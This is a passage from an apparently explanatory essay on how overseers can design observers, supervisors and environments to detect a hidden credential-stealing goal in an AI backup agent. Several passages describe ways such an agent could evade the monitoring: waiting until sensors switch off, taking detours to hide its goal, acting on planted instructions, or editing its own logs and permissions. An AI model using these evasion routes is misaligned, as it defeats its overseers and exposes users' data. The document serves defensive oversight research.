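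The designer can also change which sensors are used during a run. Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, study observers that decide after each observation which events to watch for next. In their example, event *a* followed by event *b* proves that a fault has occurred. A fixed set of sensors has to detect both events throughout the run, because neither event alone proves a fault. A dynamic observer watches only for *a* until it occurs and then only for *b*, which takes half the energy.

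For the backup agent, a dynamic observer could begin by watching for "take credentials" and "compress", then switch off both sensors once either event reveals the agent's goal. Cassez and Tripakis measure an observer by the average number of events it watches per step over a long run. That average is zero for this observer and one for a permanent credential sensor. But the reduction depends on a model in which every theft happens in the first round, because an agent that could steal later could wait until the sensors were off.

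Checking whether a given dynamic observer can diagnose every fault takes polynomial time, as with fixed sensors. Finding a good observer is much harder. Cassez and Tripakis treat the search as a game in which the first player chooses which events to watch, and the second tries to construct two runs, one with the fault and one without, that look the same for longer than the permitted delay. A winning strategy for the first player is a working observer, and their algorithm finds all such strategies at once. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of kinds of event. The doubly exponential factor in the bound is about four billion for five kinds and more than 10^308 for ten. They have no solution for the case where the designer sets no limit on the delay in advance.

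If the model also includes clocks, even fixed sensors are hard to choose. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) proves that deciding whether some set of n events is enough to diagnose faults is PSPACE-complete. Even checking a single set can be that hard.

### Restricting what the agent can do

Supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced, changes the system's behaviour instead of the log. It divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. For example, a company can usually refuse an agent's tool call but can't stop a remote server from replying with an error. After each observation, the supervisor decides which controllable events to disable. In 2026, Gu and Zhu used Petri nets to apply supervisory control to AI agents.

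To make a theft diagnosable, the supervisor has to eliminate every case where a run with the theft and a run without it look the same indefinitely. It can do this by disabling either run in each pair, but often it can disable only the one without the theft.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the log records both "read" and "take credentials" as "file access" and omits destinations, and that an authorised agent may read a second file before compressing. The log "file access, file access, compress, send" then fits both goals. Suppose also that the company can't block the credential step, because the agent can reach the credentials through software the company doesn't control. The supervisor can still disable "read" after the first file access in each round. Two file accesses in a row then prove a theft, two steps before the credentials leave.

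This design requires more actions from honest agents. Backing up 1,000 files takes 2,000 actions at two files per archive (500 rounds of four) and 3,000 at one file per archive (1,000 rounds of three).

The overseer also has to know about the rule. An overseer who didn't know that second reads were forbidden would still think the second file access might be a second read.

Sometimes the supervisor can't remove the ambiguity without blocking too much honest work. In another of the earlier variants, the thief can leave the credentials in the ordinary archive, where an accomplice collects them. The ambiguous action is the "send" that follows "read, compress". The supervisor's estimate is then {a2, b3}, so it must either allow "send" in both states or disable it in both. If it disables "send", no honest agent can finish a backup. Recording the credential step would solve this, because the supervisor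 could then disable "send" only for agents that had taken the credentials.

The company should presumably block the credential step if it can. It would also need to log the refused attempts for the overseer to learn which agents would have stolen.

### Redesigning the environment

Goal recognition design asks how to change an environment so that an observer can identify an agent's goal as early as possible. Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed it in 2014, and Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, set out a general version. They assess an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, or WCD:

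```
WCD  =  the highest cost of a path that an agent can follow towards one goal
        while the observations still fit a plan for another goal
```

If every action counts as 1, the WCD is the largest number of actions, including those the observer doesn't see, that an agent can take before its goal must become clear. With the original log, the backup agent's WCD is three, because a thief can read a file, take the credentials and compress the files while still looking honest. Recording the credential step reduces the WCD to one.

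The standard example is a grid with a starting square, S, and two possible goals:

```
G1  .   .   .   G2
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   S   .   .
```

An agent that takes a shortest route makes six moves, four up and two to one side. It can go straight up for four moves before it has to turn, so the WCD is 4. The designer can reduce this to 0 by removing one action, the move up from S. The agent then has to step left or right on its first move, which reveals its goal. Keren and colleagues compare the grid to an airport hall with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. The removed action corresponds to a barrier in front of the entrance.

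Each goal is still six moves away, so the barrier doesn't lengthen any journey. But it removes ten of the 15 shortest routes to each goal, which might matter if the remaining five became crowded.

The barrier works only on agents that always take a shortest route. An agent willing to make two extra moves can step left, go up one row, return to the middle column and continue to the top, where it is still two moves from either goal. It has then made six moves without revealing its goal. Keren and colleagues find that for agents with this much slack, the WCD is 6 with or without the barrier, and their solution for such agents uses three barriers. Their method covers agents that stray by accident and agents that deliberately imitate a route to another goal. But the designer has to decide beforehand how much extra effort an agent might make, and an agent with a valuable enough hidden goal might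 make more.

Missing sensors can also undo the benefit. If the observer can't see moves into the squares next to S, an agent can take one step unnoticed even with the barrier in place. Keren and colleagues restore a WCD of 0 by placing one sensor to the right of S. If the sensor doesn't go off, an observer who knows that the agent has moved can infer that it moved left.

A company could build a similar barrier for its backup agent by allowing access to the credential store only at the start of a session. An agent planning a theft would then have to take the credentials before reading any files. If the log recorded this, the agent's first action would reveal its goal three steps before the transfer, and honest agents would lose nothing. An agent that picked up the hidden goal later, from a planted instruction, would have to start a new session to act on it.

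These designs assume that actions have predictable results. *Goal Recognition Design*, a 2020 survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, describes a version for actions that can go wrong. If an agent ends up in the intended square only 80% of the time, a step to the right no longer proves that the agent is heading for G2. One measure for such cases averages over the possible goals, weighting each by its probability. A company might prefer a different weighting, because the goal it most needs to recognise may be very unlikely.

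The survey also covers observers who intervene while the agent is working, by questioning it, provoking it or taking actions that help tell its possible goals apart. In another approach, the observer gives the agent information about its surroundings to change its route. The survey found no work that combined changes made in advance with interventions during a run.

### Designing for people's actual behaviour

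People often deviate from the shortest route, and their deviations aren't random. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the assumption of near-optimal behaviour with a model that can learn from data in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*. They also wanted a faster method, since calculating the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) of every possible redesign soon becomes impractical.

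They generated 150,000 random grids for an agent with a given pattern of behaviour, calculated the WCD of each and trained a neural network to predict it. The network's predictions show which change to a grid should lower the WCD most. The method makes that change, or the next best if the first is impossible, and repeats until no further change seems worthwhile. On 6-by-6 grids, it reduced the WCD about as much as an exhaustive search did, in 0.2 seconds instead of about 2. On 13-by-13 grids, the exhaustive search couldn't finish a single case within an hour.

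To find out how people behave, the researchers paid 200 online workers to play 15 navigation games each. A model trained on these games correctly predicted 84% of the moves of workers who weren't in its training data. Predictions based on the assumption that people take a shortest route were correct for 71%.

A second group of 200 workers navigated 30 grids. Each worker saw either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets, and received one of two goals for each grid. The researchers counted how many moves workers with different goals shared. The grids designed with the model of human behaviour generally produced the least overlap. On these grids, a program using Bayes' rule also identified people's goals more accurately from the early part of their routes.

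The program judged the moves with the same model of human behaviour that had guided the most successful redesign, which may have favoured that design. The count of shared moves doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence. Neither result is much evidence about deception, because the workers had no reason to hide their goals.

The method also weakens the guarantee in the original definition of WCD. Kasumba and colleagues calculate WCD from the path their model predicts for each goal, not from every path the agent might take. The network's estimates are typically off by about 0.4 of a step on the larger grids. A company that wanted a guarantee could use the method to find a promising design and then calculate the exact WCD for that design alone.

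### Other aims and the cost of redesign

Pozanco, Fraga Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, developed a single method for many different aims. It first lists the best plans for each goal. It then tries removing one action at a time, then two, and so on, keeping only designs in which every goal is still reachable. For aims that concern what an agent reveals, it needs to consider only the actions in those plans. On the same 5-by-5 grid, it found these designs for agents that take a shortest route:

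| Aim | Actions removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the goal | 1 | The first move shows which goal the agent has. |
| Reveal the whole plan | 3 | The first move shows the agent's entire route. |
| Hide the goal | 4 | The first four moves are the same for both goals. |

The designer hides the goal by forcing the agent to go straight up, which protects even a careless agent. In the original grid, an agent could keep its goal private for four moves, but a careless one could reveal it with its first.

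Some of their aims don't involve inferring a goal. In one design, removing two actions keeps an agent on its way to G1 at least six moves from G2, compared with two in the original grid. If G2 were dangerous, an overseer would have six moves to respond to an agent that turned towards it, without having to guess the agent's intentions beforehand.

Pozanco and colleagues tested their method on 300 environments. On one set of grids, it found the same designs as an earlier method in about one second on average, compared with two minutes. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, it found an improvement in only about 16% of problems that involved revealing or hiding goals and plans. Some of the other environments may have had no better design, but the researchers report particular difficulty in domains with more actions. In the package-delivery domain, the method never made goals easier to recognise.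 An AI agent with a web browser and a command line has far more possible actions than any of these environments.

Removing actions can also make an agent less useful. Keren and colleagues suggest requiring every goal to stay as easy to reach as before, but this protects only the goals the designer has listed. A general-purpose agent is valuable partly because people can give it tasks that nobody anticipated, and such a task may need a removed action.

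An environment that reveals a thief's intentions reveals everyone else's too. A log detailed enough to expose credential theft may also show which employee was looking for a new job or which customer had complained. Kasumba and colleagues warn that more accurate models of human behaviour could make unethical surveillance easier.

### Designing for secrecy

The same tools can hide an agent's intentions. Yin describes research on choosing sensors so that a system learns as much as it can while its secret stays opaque to an intruder who overhears the readings. A recent example, *Enforcing Opacity in Discrete Event Systems via Delayed Observations* (2026), builds a structure containing every feasible sensor policy that preserves a form of opacity when observations arrive late, then uses it to find the best one. Cassez and Tripakis do much the same for fault diagnosis, so the main difference is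 whether the designer wants the observer to succeed or fail.

A system can also edit its log by inserting false entries or replacing real ones. This can protect a customer's data from an eavesdropper, but an agent that controlled the editing could hide a theft from the overseer.

Who controls the design matters as much as the method, because an AI agent that can change its own logging settings or permissions can use the same process to make its goals harder to infer. In the grid, it would be like a passenger who could move the barriers.

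### Revealing a goal while protecting user data

Most companies want an agent both to reveal its goal to the overseer and to keep users' data from everyone else. Computer scientists distinguish between information a program may release and information it must release. Chong (2012), in *Required Information Release*, observed that existing methods could handle permitted releases but not required ones, and proposed formal conditions for both.

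In the language of discrete-event systems, the company needs two observation maps, one for the overseer and one for outsiders. Theft must be diagnosable from what the overseer sees, and users' secrets must be opaque to outsiders.

These requirements can conflict even if the goal and the user's secret are unrelated. Suppose the backup agent works for a clinic. As in an earlier example, unusually large archives are evidence that the agent is stealing files. But someone watching the network may also infer from them that the clinic has admitted many patients. If the clinic pads every archive to the same size, it protects the patients but destroys the overseer's evidence. The clinic can satisfy both requirements by padding each archive before it is sent and giving the overseer the original size over a private channel.

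A supervisor can make thefts easier to diagnose but users' secrets harder to protect. Disabling a run never makes thefts harder to diagnose, because it can only reduce the number of innocent explanations for a log. But the disabled run may have been the one that kept an outsider from inferring a user's secret. For example, the ban on second reads might help the overseer catch thieves but also let an outsider infer how many files a patient has.

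Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, study a related problem, in which an agent wants to reveal its goal to a friend and hide the same goal from an adversary. They score a plan by the difference in what the two observers can infer:

```
score = (goals the adversary considers possible − goals the friend considers possible)
        / (total number of goals − 1)
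```

In their example, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. Each of the six possible pairs is a possible goal. The friend can tell which factory each package comes from, but the adversary can't tell the packages apart. If the truck collects both packages from A, the friend knows which pair it has and the adversary still considers all six possible, so the score is (6 − 1)/5, or 1. If it collects one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs, and the score falls to (6 − 4)/5, or 0.4.

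The truck can do this only because it knows what each observer can see and because the friend sees more. If both observers saw the same thing, the score would always be zero. A company has more freedom because it wants to reveal one fact and hide a different one. Even a single public log could do both if it recorded where each archive went but not its contents or size.

Designing a supervisor for mixed requirements is hardest when each party sees something the other can't. Suppose the overseer sees the agent's tool calls but not the exact timing of its network traffic, and an eavesdropper sees only the timing. To protect a user's secret, the supervisor has to make sure the eavesdropper's estimate always includes an innocent explanation. The supervisor can work out that estimate if it sees everything the eavesdropper sees. Otherwise, it has to allow for every estimate the eavesdropper might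 have.

If the eavesdropper also knows the supervisor's policy in advance, designing the supervisor becomes a long-unsolved problem. Yin reports that researchers have solved it mainly for cases where the two see the same events or one sees strictly more. No one yet knows whether any algorithm can solve the general case. A company with mixed requirements faces the general case in full, because it has to protect the user's secret whatever else it wants to reveal.

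The company may be able to avoid the general case by giving the supervisor a copy of everything an outsider could observe, including network timing. This isn't always possible. For example, the owner of an outside address sees what arrives there, but the company may not.

A company might also want to send part of its log to an outside auditor. Yin describes the problem of releasing as many entries as possible while keeping a secret opaque. This is harder than choosing sensors for a system whose readings the intruder overhears, because the system that decides what to release has access to entries that the recipient doesn't. Yin knows of no work on systems that choose both what to record and what to release, though a company with mixed requirements has to choose both.
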